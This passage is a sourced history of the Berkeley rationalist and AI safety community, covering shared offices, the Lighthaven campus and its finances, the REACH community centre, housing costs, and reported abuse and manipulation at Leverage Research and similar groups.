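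His first fear was that the community was speeding up dangerous AI. He thought its members had substantially helped to found DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic, three companies leading the race to build powerful AI. The Singularity Summit, for example, had helped DeepMind meet Thiel. He also guessed that safety researchers had made AI easier to sell by developing reinforcement learning from human feedback, a method that trains models on people's ratings of their answers. He thought this had attracted a great deal of investment and might have started an arms race between Microsoft and Google.

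His second fear was that living and working so close together made people think less well. Many alignment researchers had told him they found it hard to think clearly in Berkeley's social scene, and that their ideas improved when they got some distance from it. Habryka hadn't checked whether their work improved. He also thought the new offices had created an inner circle. Although he ran one of them, he had caught himself worrying about being left out of something important.

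Pace was troubled by newcomers who seemed to want a well-paid job among pleasant people. One member told him that when newcomers asked about research, it was often impossible to tell whether they were interested in it or working out how to get rewarded. Another person had joined a project to look for the next Eliezer Yudkowsky or Paul Christiano. When Pace asked which of Yudkowsky's qualities they wanted, the person turned out to know little about him and to be repeating a colleague's phrase.

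Some readers doubted that these arguments justified closing the offices. One could not see how providing desks made most of the problems on Habryka's list worse, but agreed that muddled thinking near the community was one of the better reasons to close. Another asked how a possible role in OpenAI's creation, more than seven years earlier, was relevant to an office in 2023, and wanted an example from the previous six months. One answer was that Bankman-Fried could probably have worked at the offices if they had existed five years earlier and he had asked. That is a good argument against admitting people on their reputation, but it is less clear that a free desk would have made his fraud worse.

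People also disagreed about the motives of the AI companies. In the comments on *Shutting Down the Lightcone Offices*, one reader thought that Anthropic built advanced models largely to have a say alongside its rivals. Another objected that Anthropic might simply want to build a godlike AI before its rivals did. Whether housing someone who might later join Anthropic was harmful depended on questions like this, which a landlord could not easily answer.

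Habryka suspected that part of his gloom was ordinary dismay at watching his friends' scene become professional, and that people in his position often invent sophisticated reasons for preferring the old days. Pace had thought for most of the previous six months that the community was still worth supporting, and wanted to move on mainly because Lightcone could do something better with its time. Before the closure, he interviewed 16 members for about 45 minutes each. He learned of benefits he hadn't known about, which made him more hopeful about building such places.

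### FAR Labs and Constellation

When the Lightcone Offices shut in March 2023, FAR AI had to find somewhere else to work, and that month it opened its own shared office in downtown Berkeley. The office had about 30 members that September, most of them from four organisations, according to Ben Goldhaber's *Announcing FAR Labs, an AI safety coworking space* (2023).

FAR Labs covered its daily running costs with members' dues, breaking even or losing a little, and used grants for workshops and visitors. Applicants had to be working on AI safety or a closely related area, such as raising money for the field, and FAR Labs preferred whole organisations to individuals. This made it more businesslike than the Lightcone Offices. Paying for desks gives an organisation a reason to give up those it no longer needs, but a researcher with no employer may be unable to pay. FAR Labs aimed for 40 to 50 members,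 and a later job advert, *Co-working Space Manager*, mentions over 40 people working there.

Redwood Research, a non-profit that studies AI safety, set up Constellation, a larger Berkeley workspace, at about the same time as the Lightcone Offices started. Habryka named both workspaces as a reason people in the area had become more anxious about status. Much less is public about Constellation's budget than about Lightcone's. By 2025 Constellation offered a programme for "visiting fellows", a name the Singularity Institute had used for its volunteers in Santa Clara. Short-term visitors could also write to ask for a place.

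In January 2025, organisers in San Francisco sent out a proposal for something similar, *100-200 person coworking & events space in SF*. They admired the Berkeley buildings but pointed out that OpenAI, Anthropic and most of the start-up investors were across the bay. They planned to mix effective altruists and safety researchers with people from technology companies, which would have made Habryka's first worry more pressing and perhaps his second less so.

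### Lighthaven

The old hotel was the Rose Garden Inn, a slightly ramshackle group of buildings in Berkeley. Lightcone completed the purchase at the beginning of November 2022, about a week before FTX went bankrupt. A company owned by Jaan Tallinn, the Skype co-founder and early donor to the Singularity Institute, lent Lightcone $20 million, of which $16.5 million was for the purchase and the rest for renovation. The renovation cost more than that, and grants from Open Philanthropy and the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which distributes money mainly on Tallinn's behalf, paid for much of the difference.

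FTX had also funded Lightcone, and the bankrupt company's estate later sued to recover the money. Tallinn provided $1.7 million towards a settlement, partly as an advance on his future donations. Habryka thinks that the campus was probably a good idea even without FTX, but that nobody would have taken the risk if FTX's money hadn't been around at the time.

Lightcone called the place Lighthaven and opened it for bookings in September 2023. It had seven buildings with at least 34 bedrooms in total, plus gardens, a gym, an outdoor bar and rooms for talks. One early guest compared it to a superbly run house party crossed with Disneyland. Lightcone had meant to move its offices there, but after they closed it turned the campus into a place for conferences, retreats and courses, where guests could again discuss AI in the evening and sleep on site.

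Retreats and conferences now cost roughly $100 to $250 per person per day, though Lightcone gave large discounts or charged nothing for events it thought did enough good. At the ordinary price, a week for the 76 people at the Oakland summit would have cost between $53,000 and $133,000, more than many of the young organisations there could have afforded.

For groups it knew well, Lightcone tried to split the benefit of each booking equally. The organisers stated the most they would pay, Lightcone estimated what the event would cost it, and they settled on the midpoint. If an event cost Lightcone $20,000 to host and was worth $40,000 to the organisers, they paid $30,000. On average, organisers valued their events at about twice the cost, so Lightcone concluded that Lighthaven produced about $1.33 of value for every dollar it charged. Organisers had a reason to give a low figure, since it would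 reduce their bill, and many of them raised their estimates after the event. But the $1.33 figure only measures what events were worth to the people who held them, and does not account for Habryka's worry that their work might be harmful.

A reader later asked why Lightcone was raising money for Lighthaven when it had closed a similar place because it might have been doing harm. Habryka replied that charging people had made relations with them much less strange and sycophantic. Only 10 to 20 people worked there permanently, including his own team, and he felt good about supporting all of them. He also said the campus was less insular because it held big events for people from neighbouring communities.

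These changes address narrow thinking better than they address the risk of speeding up AI. Conference guests from elsewhere bring other opinions and leave after the weekend. But a venue that charges has a reason to accept anyone who can pay. A Lightcone employee was happy to do business with people of any worldview, and said the team's opinions mostly affected who got a discount. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, later spoke at an event at Lighthaven, and a critic of Lightcone objected that it was giving a platform to people working on something that could destroy the world.

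### Lighthaven's use and finances

Lighthaven had its busiest year so far in 2025. Lightcone Infrastructure's *Our 2026 Fundraiser* lists more than 35 programmes and large events, attended by many thousands of people. Outside organisations ran nearly all of them. Lightcone itself held LessOnline, a festival for bloggers that attracted over 600 people and made a profit of $50,000 to $100,000, and Inkhaven, where 41 writers had to publish something every day in November. About half the writers needed help with the fee, and Inkhaven lost about $50,000, including the income from other bookings Lightcone had turned away.

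The Lighthaven campus belongs to Lighthaven LLC, a company owned by Lightcone, according to *Lighthaven DC* (2026), a study of whether Washington could have a similar campus. The company owes $20 million on an interest-only loan, so the roughly $1 million (5%) it pays each year does not reduce the debt.

In 2025 Lighthaven took in about $3.2 million and spent $3.6 million, including interest. It earned about $600,000 before interest, but needed about $400,000 in donations after it. About $300,000 of the spending was property tax, and Lightcone had applied for an exemption. If Lightcone gets the exemption and a refund, the campus's shortfall for the year will fall to about $100,000.

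Lightcone's other work, mostly LessWrong, used about $1.7 million of donations in 2025. Lightcone also had to pay $1 million in interest deferred from the year before, which brought the total to $3.1 million. Late that year Habryka warned that if he couldn't raise $1.4 million, he would probably close the organisation and start selling the campus. Lightcone's online appeal eventually showed $1,457,155, above that minimum but well short of its $2 million goal.

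Having many friends nearby helps people in Berkeley start organisations, but it has also made it harder for Lightcone to raise money from one of its main funders, the Survival and Flourishing Fund. The fund asks a panel of advisers to recommend grants, and advisers with a conflict of interest have to stand aside. About half the panel has usually had to do so when Lightcone applied, because many advisers are friends of its staff.

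The biggest customer in 2025 was MATS, which booked the campus for five months and paid about $1.2 million, well over a third of the year's revenue. It has since arranged to hold its summer programme in its own building. Habryka expected other clients to pay more per day in the long run, but not to fill the whole gap in 2026. The forecast was still for revenue to rise slightly that year, to about $3.5 million, which should have been enough to cover the interest. In June 2026, however, the campus had few bookings for the autumn.

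## What the concentration cost newcomers and groups in other cities

Lighthaven and the shared offices mostly served people who had bought a ticket or already worked in the field. Someone who moved to Berkeley without a job there or a room in a group house found few ways into the large community nearby.

### Getting invited

Much of the social life took place in people's homes, and hosts invited people they knew. This made it hard for newcomers to get invited, because the easiest place to meet residents was at their parties.

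Residents had little reason to help newcomers. Someone with four friends at home and twenty more within walking distance can fill every evening without meeting a stranger. Sarah Spikes, who had helped find and fund group houses in Berkeley since 2015, thought that many people there were "already at capacity" for social connections. Posting as stardust, she added that many of them preferred to talk to one person at a time, which uses up evenings quickly.

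The community's local website listed Spikes as the contact for new arrivals, most of whom asked her how to get involved. In *Reflections on Berkeley REACH*, she recalled that she could point them to a few public meetups, but had to admit that most of the interesting conversations happened at private events, and she couldn't invite people to other people's houses. She offered to meet them so she could vouch for them, but they rarely accepted, and she generally never heard from them again. She didn't say how many there were, and some may have got involved without her help.

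People who had got in could also be lonely. Spikes had heard residents say so in public since the winter solstice of 2014, and she included herself. LessWrong's page on the region quotes notes on one solstice by Raymond Arnold, a community organiser. According to the notes, people kept coming to the Bay Area for a community that wasn't there, and everyone was trying to get time with a tiny number of well-connected people.

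In 2017 Arnold ran the Hufflepuff Unconference, a meeting about how to make the local community more welcoming. He named it after the *Harry Potter* school house known for loyalty and hard work. Spikes joined the welcoming committee that formed as a result. The committee increased the number of events open to everybody from one a year to one every few months. It also wrote a guide to being more welcoming and started a discussion about writing down the group's norms. Several other plans for events failed, partly because the organisers had no convenient venue.

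### Berkeley REACH

Spikes decided to provide the place herself. She wanted somewhere people could hold events, work during the day, drop in for a chat, bring their children or sleep for a few nights. She first considered buying a disused church, but it made more sense to try the idea in a rented building.

CFAR's office had partly served this purpose until CFAR began to require badges. When Spikes held a weekly effective altruism meetup there in February 2018, her guests had to get past a gate that was sometimes locked, a locked door and a locked lift.

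In March Spikes rented the ground floor of Event Horizon, one of the group houses, for $4,500 a month. The space had been an office for MIRI and CFAR, then a café that held rationalist meetups, and in 2017 somebody hastily turned it into four bedrooms. Spikes called it the Berkeley Rationality and Effective Altruism Community Hub, or REACH. She paid the first two months' rent herself and spent about $1,000 more on furnishings, snacks and supplies.

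The Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA), where she had worked as a software developer until that February, declined to fund her because her group had no track record and no clear measure of success. The Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative (BERI), a local grant-maker, also refused, partly because REACH was not yet a registered charity. Small donors kept the place open by pledging $2,500 a month in just over two weeks. With one-off gifts and income from two guest rooms, this barely covered the rent.

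In June the landlady raised the rent to $6,000. Wild, Alexanian and Arnold appealed for help, putting the shortfall at $2,260 a month. They explained that REACH couldn't simply move to a cheaper house, because turning a home into a community centre required a city permit, which would take at least five to eight months. Supporters gave about $18,000 in one-off donations that month, which paid an $11,000 deposit on a lease that ran until the end of August 2019.

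By September, REACH's monthly pledges of $4,478 and about $1,500 from its guest rooms added up to about $6,000. That left nothing to pay a manager, although running REACH took 10 to 30 hours a week. Spikes had taken a part-time job elsewhere to pay her own bills.

About 300 different people visited between 26 April and 30 August 2018, signing in 909 times. Spikes guessed that visitors signed in for at most 80% of visits, so there were probably at least 1,136, or about nine a day. The rent for those four months was around $23,000, or about $20 a visit. Some of the 300 were travellers, but that is still a high number for a community of roughly 400.

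REACH held three to six events a week, including meetups on the risk of engineered diseases and game days that drew about 40 people. By May the guest rooms were occupied at least three-quarters of the time. Spikes had the least success with children, because the rooms were poorly soundproofed and the adults wanted to talk. Strangers could now walk in without an invitation, but they might still feel awkward inside. Some of the roughly 40 people who answered a July survey didn't know when they could drop in or whether they had to keep quiet.

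Running a public room also meant deciding whom to keep out. The writer Benjamin Hoffman, one of REACH's first supporters, stopped contributing in late 2018. He argued in *Why I am no longer supporting REACH* that people may exclude anyone they like from their own living room, but that a community space needs standards its members can understand and has to explain its decisions to them. Spikes, who had no experience of investigating complaints, set up a panel to do it and later regretted how long this had taken.

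According to Spikes, BERI awarded REACH $24,000 in October and CEA gave $14,000 towards the rent in December. The EA Meta Fund, which supports effective altruist organisations, gave $5,000 for the panel. It isn't clear when or why REACH closed.

### The argument over whether Berkeley needed it

Hoffman's *Humans need places* made the case for REACH in April 2018. He thought that anyone who had helped recruit people into a community had a moral obligation to help look after them once they arrived, and that otherwise the community would draw people in and burn them out. He also complained that funders who require a measurable result in advance would never pay for this sort of work. CEA's later grant suggests he was too pessimistic, though Spikes had to run REACH for months before she had any figures to show.

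One commenter called it ludicrous to build another community space in the Bay Area, which already had countless group houses and constant conferences and parties. But the people who wrote to Spikes couldn't get into the existing houses, so another private one would not have helped them.

A visitor to Berkeley made more careful objections to REACH. The visitor had worked in CFAR's office and found that getting in took about a minute. If travellers needed beds, the visitor argued, someone could set up a web page and pay existing houses to take them. An easy place to go might even harm visitors with few connections, who could settle for it instead of trying to get into more private circles, where they would gain more. The visitor also worried that REACH was becoming the community's public face and that it looked poor. People who had read about plans to change the world might turn up, find a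 second-hand clothes exchange, and decide that nobody there was serious.

Supporters answered that CFAR didn't seem to want its office to be a community centre, because it had workshops to run. They also pointed out that each public event in a group house had to be arranged separately, and that residents who agreed to host sometimes wanted their home to themselves when the night came.

The visitor was probably right about beds, since the online form that visitors to Berkeley could use by 2025 did much the same job without a separate building. The supporters had the better argument about events, because a household can lend out a couch far more easily than it can open its living room to strangers several evenings a week. After a later visit, the critic liked how REACH had changed and noted that the back rooms no longer looked like a thrift shop.

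Seattle's group found a cheaper solution, a group house that anyone in the community could visit. People who lived elsewhere paid for its several unoccupied rooms. Hoffman had suggested that communities where housing was cheaper could manage with spare space in people's homes, but that the Bay Area had none.

### Organisers who left other cities

Zvi Mowshowitz, a writer in New York, supported REACH but worried about the places that Berkeley's newcomers had left. He was responding to *The Craft is Not The Community* (Constantin, 2017), which described Berkeley as a haven for people who didn't fit in elsewhere. Constantin was glad the haven existed and lived on a street with friends as neighbours, but she thought the community was doing badly at projects aimed at the outside world.

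Mowshowitz (2017), in *What Is Rationalist Berkley's Community Culture*, wrote that many of the best people in other cities were moving to Berkeley, "hollowing out and devastating their local communities", and then settling into a place that encouraged them to live pleasantly instead of doing important work. He thought they were comfortable doing this because they believed local groups existed to supply the real community with people. He added that when they weren't being careful, they said "the rationalist community" to mean the rationalists in Berkeley.

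Mowshowitz gave no figures for the losses, and he relied on Constantin's account of life in Berkeley. But a small group can easily suffer in the way he described. In early 2018 mingyuan, who had started a meetup the year before, published the results of interviews with members and organisers of eight groups around the world. Every group depended on at least one very committed organiser, and almost all the successful ones had two or more. Committed people are also the most likely to move across a country for the community. If a group has twenty regulars and both its organisers leave, it loses a tenth of its members and possibly everyone who arranges its meetings.

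Some groups coped with losing their organisers. A former organiser in Austin, Texas, who had doubted that Berkeley was a good hub, left only because MIRI offered them a job. Their successor ran the group better, and it was growing. The New York group also found a new organiser after its first one left for the Santa Clara house in 2010. Both accounts come from groups that survived, and a group that collapsed after its organiser left would have had nobody to write about it.

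mingyuan took almost the opposite view from Mowshowitz. The same post listed moves to Berkeley among the good things that meetups produce, because of the jobs and collaborators there, though mingyuan knew that the subject was controversial. LessWrong's page preserves the original wording, which recommended "moving to the Bay", but the post now has "a major hub" in place of "the Bay".

While Mowshowitz and Constantin were arguing, Arnold was driving across the country to live in Berkeley for a more personal reason. People there had treated saving the world as an ordinary thing to attempt when he visited, and he said this had changed his life.

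Who was right depends on what movers would have done at home, which nobody has measured. Some evidence suggests they could have done a lot. One defender of REACH credited the Boston meetup with much of the enthusiasm and volunteer work that let the physicist Max Tegmark launch the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with risks from advanced technology. The institute then got Elon Musk involved with AI, which the same person thought was probably good but admitted was debatable. If Boston's volunteers had all moved to Berkeley a few years earlier, this might not have happened.

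According to *Thoughts on the REACH Patreon*, Berkeley had a surplus of people who would have run events if given the opportunity. Some of them could probably have run a whole group in another city.

In May 2018, Evan Gaensbauer answered both Mowshowitz and Hoffman in a post called *The Berkeley Community & The Rest Of Us*. It received 70 comments, and Gaensbauer published a follow-up four years later.

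By 2023 people were making the same complaint about San Francisco. *PSA*, written by a former resident, reported that people moved to Berkeley even more readily from the rest of the Bay Area than from the East Coast, because the move was easier. Some who worked in San Francisco or the South Bay put up with awful commutes to live near their friends. One person who replied had lived in Berkeley, Oakland and San Francisco, and thought the best way into the community was still to live in a group house, most of which were in Berkeley or north Oakland. Even in downtown Oakland, they could no longer walk to friends' houses. After moving to San Francisco, they hardly knew the newer arrivals, but didn't much mind because they already had enough friends.

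A reader in Portland, Oregon, doubted that a community needed to be so big. Portland had about 20 regulars, enough for a few close friends and a good range of opinions. The reader didn't expect to get much more out of 200, except mainly for dating and professional contacts. A Berkeley resident replied that the size of the community there made things like a rationalist choir possible.

Local groups still exist in many other cities. Astral Codex Ten's *Meetups Everywhere Spring 2026* (2026) lists meetups in more than 180 cities for readers of the blog, which succeeded Slate Star Codex. In 2011 the Singularity Institute counted fewer than 30 places with a LessWrong group. Some of the 180 may meet only when the blog advertises them, and the list doesn't show how many had lost their best organisers, but it is hard to reconcile with the idea that the move to Berkeley emptied the groups in other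 cities.

### The house in Manchester

In November 2017 a British member who posted as bendini proposed building a new community in Manchester, England, where housing was much cheaper. The proposal followed a long list of criticisms of the existing community. One criticism, quoted on LessWrong's page, was that enthusiastic people went to Berkeley, stopped posting online, and seemed different six months later. A reader who had made the move asked what was supposed to have happened to them. Another reader suggested a less sinister explanation, that people with friends nearby have less need to post.

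Few readers wanted to go to Manchester. One reader in the Bay Area preferred relying on a job, a family and a world-class city to trusting the founder of something new, which they thought was much riskier.

Several people did share a house in Manchester, but the owner later wrote that housemates had left without notice while the owner was away, owing about £3,000 in rent and bills. Someone replied that the amounts were disputed. According to the owner, the only earlier disagreement was with a housemate whose tip about possible problems with the building had helped cut £1,800 from the purchase price, and who now wanted some of that saving deducted from the debt. The owner concluded that the Manchester community was doomed because nobody would risk sharing a house with its members again.

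The sum, roughly $4,000, was less than a month's rent for REACH in the summer of 2018. When REACH suddenly ran short of money that June, its supporters quickly made up the difference. A group house in Berkeley that lost several tenants could also advertise to hundreds of people who already knew about it. Manchester had cheap housing but no such pool of donors or housemates, so one quarrel could do far more damage. Later proposals to move the entire community would have had to solve the same problem.

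### Rent and visas

High rents helped determine who could live in Berkeley. *Priced Out of the Bay* (Fischer and White, 2026) puts Bay Area rents at twice the national average. The median home there cost $1.4 million in early 2026, compared with $425,000 nationally. Fischer and White used anonymous credit records to follow people who left. Those who moved to another state between 2015 and 2019 went to neighbourhoods where the median rent was $987 a month lower. Five years later, they were about a third more likely to own a home than before they left.

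People who left the Bay Area between 2014 and 2025 were on average seven years younger than neighbours who stayed, and had more than twice as much student debt. Fischer and White suspect that many of them wanted to buy a home but couldn't afford one there. This fits the experience of rationalists who needed more space once they had children. However, the study covers the general population, and it leaves out people who never moved to the region because of the rents.

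Leaving the Bay Area could also cost people money. Those who moved to other states arrived in neighbourhoods where income per person was about $17,300 a year lower, while the lower rent saved a household less than $12,000. A programmer who could keep a Bay Area salary would be much better off, but someone who had to take a local job might not be.

The rationalists who could most easily afford to come were therefore those who had good salaries, were willing to share housing, or had someone to help them. One person knew of perhaps a dozen people in Berkeley's community whom others were supporting financially. Sharing also depended on finding housemates. In July 2017, another house on Ward Street was on offer at $4,100 a month for three bedrooms, or $1,367 each. People could ask for a single room but had to hope two others would want the rest.

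Foreigners also needed permission to stay. In May 2016 the careers charity 80,000 Hours told supporters that it was moving from Britain and hoped to finish by October, but it did not have visas for all its staff until April 2017. The charity had money, trustees and jobs to offer. A reader abroad with none of these would have found moving much harder, and could visit for a few weeks but could not stay and look for work as an American could.

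US visa rules may also have protected European groups from some of the losses Mowshowitz described, by making it harder for members to move to the Bay Area. In 2018 Berlin had a reading group, social meetups and regular sessions for practising rationality, run by different people, so the community there didn't depend on any one organiser. In 2023 a commenter called Berlin Europe's hub, though another wondered whether London was bigger.

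### Moving after a good weekend

Lighthaven gave people a new reason to move to Berkeley. In December 2025 the organiser of an annual rationalist gathering in New York, who posts as Screwtape, described a typical case, a composite of several real people. A man goes to LessOnline, the bloggers' festival at Lighthaven, and spends the weekend talking late into the night with strangers who soon feel like old friends. He moves to Berkeley for more of this, then finds that about half the people he met live in places like Austin, Seattle or New York. Others are a train ride away in San Jose or San Francisco. He also has to work and cook his own dinner, whereas the festival provided meals, and eventually he wishes he could live at the venue.

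Screwtape considered this a fairly good outcome. Others never became as involved as they had hoped, and some left with hard feelings. A festival gathers people from many cities who have all kept the weekend free, so it shows little about what an ordinary weekday is like in the host city.

Screwtape was advertising tickets for the New York event in the same post, but had also worked at many events at Lighthaven and agreed that Berkeley had more rationalists than anywhere else in the world. Screwtape advised readers to find out the home cities of the people they had actually talked to. At the New York gathering, Screwtape had spent the most time with people from Boston, and so moved to Boston in November 2019. The pandemic shut down most social life within months, but Screwtape still thought the move had been an excellent decision.

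## When housemates were also colleagues and employers

People who found both a room and a job in the community often got them from the same small group. This was convenient, but a single quarrel could put both at risk.

Suppose a researcher works for a small organisation, rents a room from one colleague and is going out with another. If the relationship ends badly, the two will still see each other at breakfast and at work. Moving to a flat of their own would be expensive for the researcher. In 2017, $5,000 would have covered three and a half to five months in a room on Ward Street, depending on the house, but less than two and a half months in a one-bedroom flat at Berkeley's median rent. Another group house would be cheaper, but its residents may be friends of the former partner and may have heard only one side. If the researcher has a complaint about a colleague, whoever hears it probably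 knows them both and may depend on the same donors. If the researcher's friends all live in the same building, there is also no friend outside it to tell them that the arrangement is odd.

A person with savings or an outside job can leave a troubled group much earlier. Elizabeth Van Nostrand, who knew many members of such groups, told Brennan (2025) that she had seen the same organisation treat some people very well and others very badly. She thought a major difference was whether they felt secure enough to push back or leave. Brennan's article in the magazine Asterisk, *Why Are There So Many Rationalist Cults?*, is the fullest investigation of the subject.

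### Leverage Research

Leverage Research combined these roles more completely than any other well-documented organisation. About a year after moving to the Oakland house where it held the 2013 summit, it took over a four-storey apartment building by Lake Merritt. Laurenson (2026) writes in *The Inside Story Of Leverage Research 1.0* that many members lived in buildings that its leaders controlled, and that foreign members' visas depended on their jobs. A foreign member who resigned could therefore lose their salary, their home and the right to stay in the country.

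Staff also acted as each other's therapists, mostly without training. In a technique called charting, they drew diagrams linking a person's actions to the beliefs behind them, then tried to change those beliefs. Some people found this very helpful. One researcher, who had suffered from cluster headaches since she was seven, said they were still much better eight years after a session. But sessions also left people shaking or screaming, sometimes for hours. From 2017, many staff added bodywork, a form of therapeutic touch.

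James Dama, a physicist, moved to California that year to join Leverage's start-up incubator, which soon fell apart. He switched to the psychology programme, where one of his two girlfriends was his superior. In mid-2018 a colleague fetched him because this girlfriend was having spasms and screaming. After he helped her, nightmares and pains he hadn't had for years came back. He broke up with his other girlfriend, who worked elsewhere and whom he had hoped to marry, and so lost one of his closest ties outside the organisation.

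In July 2018 Emily Crotteau, who was skilled at bodywork, called a meeting about its dangers. She had listed bad headaches, fever and nausea, and colleagues added panic attacks and paralysis. She wanted to slow the research down. She said that Leverage's founder, Geoff Anders, told her she had done something bad by making people less willing to experiment. Anders told Laurenson he believed Crotteau and her friends were trying to monopolise bodywork. He also had reason to want quick results, because he had promised Peter Thiel in 2017 that within three years Leverage would find or train ten "masters" of their disciplines. Crotteau thought about leaving, but stayed because she expected things to get worse and didn't want to abandon her colleagues.

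Anders had relationships with people who worked for him. In April 2018 one of them discovered that he was secretly involved with another colleague, with whom he practised bodywork. He later called this "the worst thing I've done". Many staff believed his romantic choices affected who got the organisation's resources. It's hard to know whether they were right, but he could hardly have proved them wrong while he was dating employees.

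By the end of that year some members had come to believe that harmful mental "objects", which a few of them called demons, could pass from one person to another. Tee Barnett's group told him he was spreading them and asked him to stop seeing a good friend. He refused and left the group. Some colleagues also claimed to sense things at a distance. Nevin Freeman, one of the first employees, wanted them to tell him whether somebody was standing behind a wall. They brought him other examples, but none convinced him. Anders broke up most of the organisation in 2019.

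One person who left that year describes the aftermath in an unsigned account, *Post-Leverage Effects in More Detail*. The writer had come to believe that any therapist without Leverage's tools was a hack, and therapy brought back memories of Leverage, which made it harder to get help than it would be after leaving an ordinary job. It took about a year before the writer could get through a session without dissociating intensely.

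Other former members remember Leverage differently. A former employee who posted as prevlev anon had two partners and a counsellor from outside the organisation while working there, and talked to all of them about the work without feeling that this broke the secrecy rules. In 2021 Zoe Curzi published the first detailed account of the harm she had suffered. Several former colleagues were grateful, but many disputed what she had written about other people. Leverage offered to reimburse former staff for therapy, and conceded that its information policy had made some ordinary dealings with outsiders harder than it had intended.

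Friends knew much of this long before anyone published it. The anonymous post *Common knowledge about Leverage Research 1.0* (2021) aimed to record facts that people close to Leverage took for granted but a stranger could not have found in any one place. It also said that Anders had asked everyone who left to sign an unofficial agreement not to speak badly of Leverage. One reader wanted to see the wording, because an agreement that forbade only criticism would distort what outsiders heard.

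The sources also have overlapping roles. Laurenson had professional fact-checkers, but she is a close friend of Dama's, and she says in *The Story Behind 'The Inside Story Of Leverage Research 1.0'* that she socialises with many former members. According to Morris (2026), in *Crying Through the Walls*, Laurenson received $35,000 from the Survival and Flourishing Fund. Jaan Tallinn backs the fund and also gave Leverage its first $100,000. Morris calls Laurenson's article paid propaganda, but that goes too far, because much of the article is damaging to Anders, including some of what he says in it himself.

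*Lydia Laurenson The Inside Story of Leverage Research* reproduces a more useful criticism from Oliver Habryka, who had interned at Leverage. He thought nearly everything in the article was literally true, but that its emphasis was wrong and that it was unfair to Curzi. He also said that several people had clearly had psychotic breaks, but Laurenson had found little evidence of any, and neither was relying on a diagnosis.

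### The Asterisk interviews

Brennan interviewed ten people who had been associated with groups including Leverage, the circle around Ziz LaSota, and Black Lotus, a Burning Man camp led by Brent Dill. Brennan is a rationalist, and the interviewees included former partners and the father of their child's best friend. These ties probably made people speak more frankly, but they may also have made Brennan kinder to the community than a stranger would have been. By Brennan's count, the community has produced perhaps half a dozen small groups with very strange beliefs, and some of these groups seem to have hurt nobody.

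Most of the interviewees insisted that beliefs were the main cause and that isolation only made things worse. They had joined a community that admired people for acting on unusual conclusions, and many of them thought the future of humanity was at stake. People who had nowhere else to go were easier to mistreat. The most damaging groups also spent hours at a time discussing their own members' feelings and motives, with no outside task to show them whether they were making progress. The team at Leverage that developed a cryptocurrency did have such a task, and it stayed fairly ordinary.

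The house on Benton Street is a good test of how much the overlap matters, because the Singularity Institute gave its volunteers beds, food and work, much as Leverage later did, and the volunteers believed just as firmly that the world depended on them. Mike Blume arrived depressed, lonely and unemployed. In the mornings he told himself that the entire future depended on his getting out of bed to learn programming. He later said that nobody could live like that for ever, but he recovered, and he now works as a programmer and gives money to charity.

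Depending on one organisation for everything didn't always end badly. Benton Street differed from Leverage in ways that probably helped. Residents' first stays were short, they worked on things that outsiders could judge, and the institute was pleased when people left for ordinary jobs. At Leverage, managers who disliked firing people moved them from one team to another, and some people who eventually left had forgotten how to manage everyday life alone.

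Outsiders sometimes made the isolation worse. Leverage's members had to defend or apologise for their employer at parties, so they went to fewer parties. Brennan therefore advises friends of someone in a troubled group to stay in touch and talk about things other than the group. This advice is sensible, but it leaves open who should warn prospective recruits.

LaSota's circle was much more isolated. Acquaintances told Brennan that people who joined typically vanished from the internet for months. The group had no former members to interview, so any account of life inside it is partly guesswork. Brennan links it to six violent deaths, and several people connected with it were facing criminal charges in August 2025, when the article appeared. One man accused of murdering a witness seems to have had little contact with LaSota beyond reading her blog, in which case shared housing can't explain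 what he is accused of.

These causes are also hard to separate in Jessica Taylor's experience at MIRI. In *My experience at and around MIRI and CFAR* (Taylor, 2021), she says she did some of her best research there and met many of her friends through the institute and the community around it. In 2017 she spent three weeks in hospital with delusions that she had demonic powers. She attributed them partly to her work and her social circle, which both focused on the end of the world, but she had also been taking psychedelics.

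### Complaints among friends

When a member of Black Lotus objected to something Dill had done, Dill would ask several other followers to talk to the person. Even if three out of four told him he was in the wrong, he could send the one who agreed with him. The objector would then hear that a friend saw nothing wrong, and would never learn that the other three had sided with them.

Dill also worked and volunteered for CFAR. In 2018 two people accused him of using drugs and emotional manipulation to push them into extreme sexual situations during relationships with him. Both had been 19, about half his age. CFAR had investigated earlier claims, and its committee circulated a summary that largely cleared him, describing him as an ally and "an important community hub and driver". After a public outcry, CFAR called its response "terribly inadequate", disbanded the committee and banned him from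 its events. He did not respond to Bloomberg's request for comment.

Bloomberg reported the case in March 2023, in an article that *Abuse in LessWrong and rationalist communities in Bloomberg* quotes at length. The reporter interviewed eight women from the rationalist, effective altruist and AI safety scenes. Five women said that men in the community had committed sexual assault or misconduct against them. One woman said that after she confronted a prominent AI researcher, she lost job offers and invitations to speak. Rochelle Shen, who had run a group house, recalled a mediator telling her to think of the accused man's career and of the consequences for the community. The events took place at dinners, parties and workplaces as well as in houses, so the article is mainly evidence of what happened to complaints when the people involved had the same friends and worked in the same industry.

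Some readers thought the article was misleading because it gave few dates and didn't say which of the men the community had since excluded. One said that Dill was no longer allowed in the group house where the reader lived. This reader also believed that no MIRI researcher had had a psychotic break in about a decade, which is hard to reconcile with Taylor's account unless she had already left.

Others answered that CFAR had stood by Dill until the public objected. One of them also quoted an apology from Anna Salamon for helping to ostracise someone else. Salamon admitted that this person's criticism of her and her colleagues had influenced her, though she hadn't realised it at the time. She concluded that people should share what they know about a person and let others decide whom to talk to. Her apology shows that friends who judge accusations within their own group can also be unfair to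 the accused.

In a further reply, a reader argued that the named cases were a poor guide to the unnamed ones because they would tend to be those the community had handled better. A woman whose friends had supported her could safely let Bloomberg identify the man, while one who had faced retaliation had good reason to refuse. Another reader objected that some of the anonymous women might never have complained to anyone in the community.

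At Leverage, a woman formally accused a senior member of sexual abuse and misconduct. Leverage investigated the complaint itself and decided that he had "acted with bad judgment", according to Anders. The man denies any wrongdoing and says she was a former girlfriend, not a colleague. Because people at Leverage lived together and dated each other as well as working together, it was unclear whether this was a matter for an employer.

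### Conflict in ordinary group houses

Most trouble at home was far less serious. In January 2021, sapphire wrote *Group house norms really do seem toxic to many people* to warn readers who were thinking of returning to the Bay Area after the worst of the pandemic. The writer had spent about a year at Decision Tree, the eight-bedroom house in north Oakland for people who needed help getting on their feet. Residents quarrelled about cleanliness, noise, politics and how much clothing to wear in the common rooms. Factions formed easily in a house that size, and when rooms were empty, residents needed the rent too badly to be choosy about who moved in.

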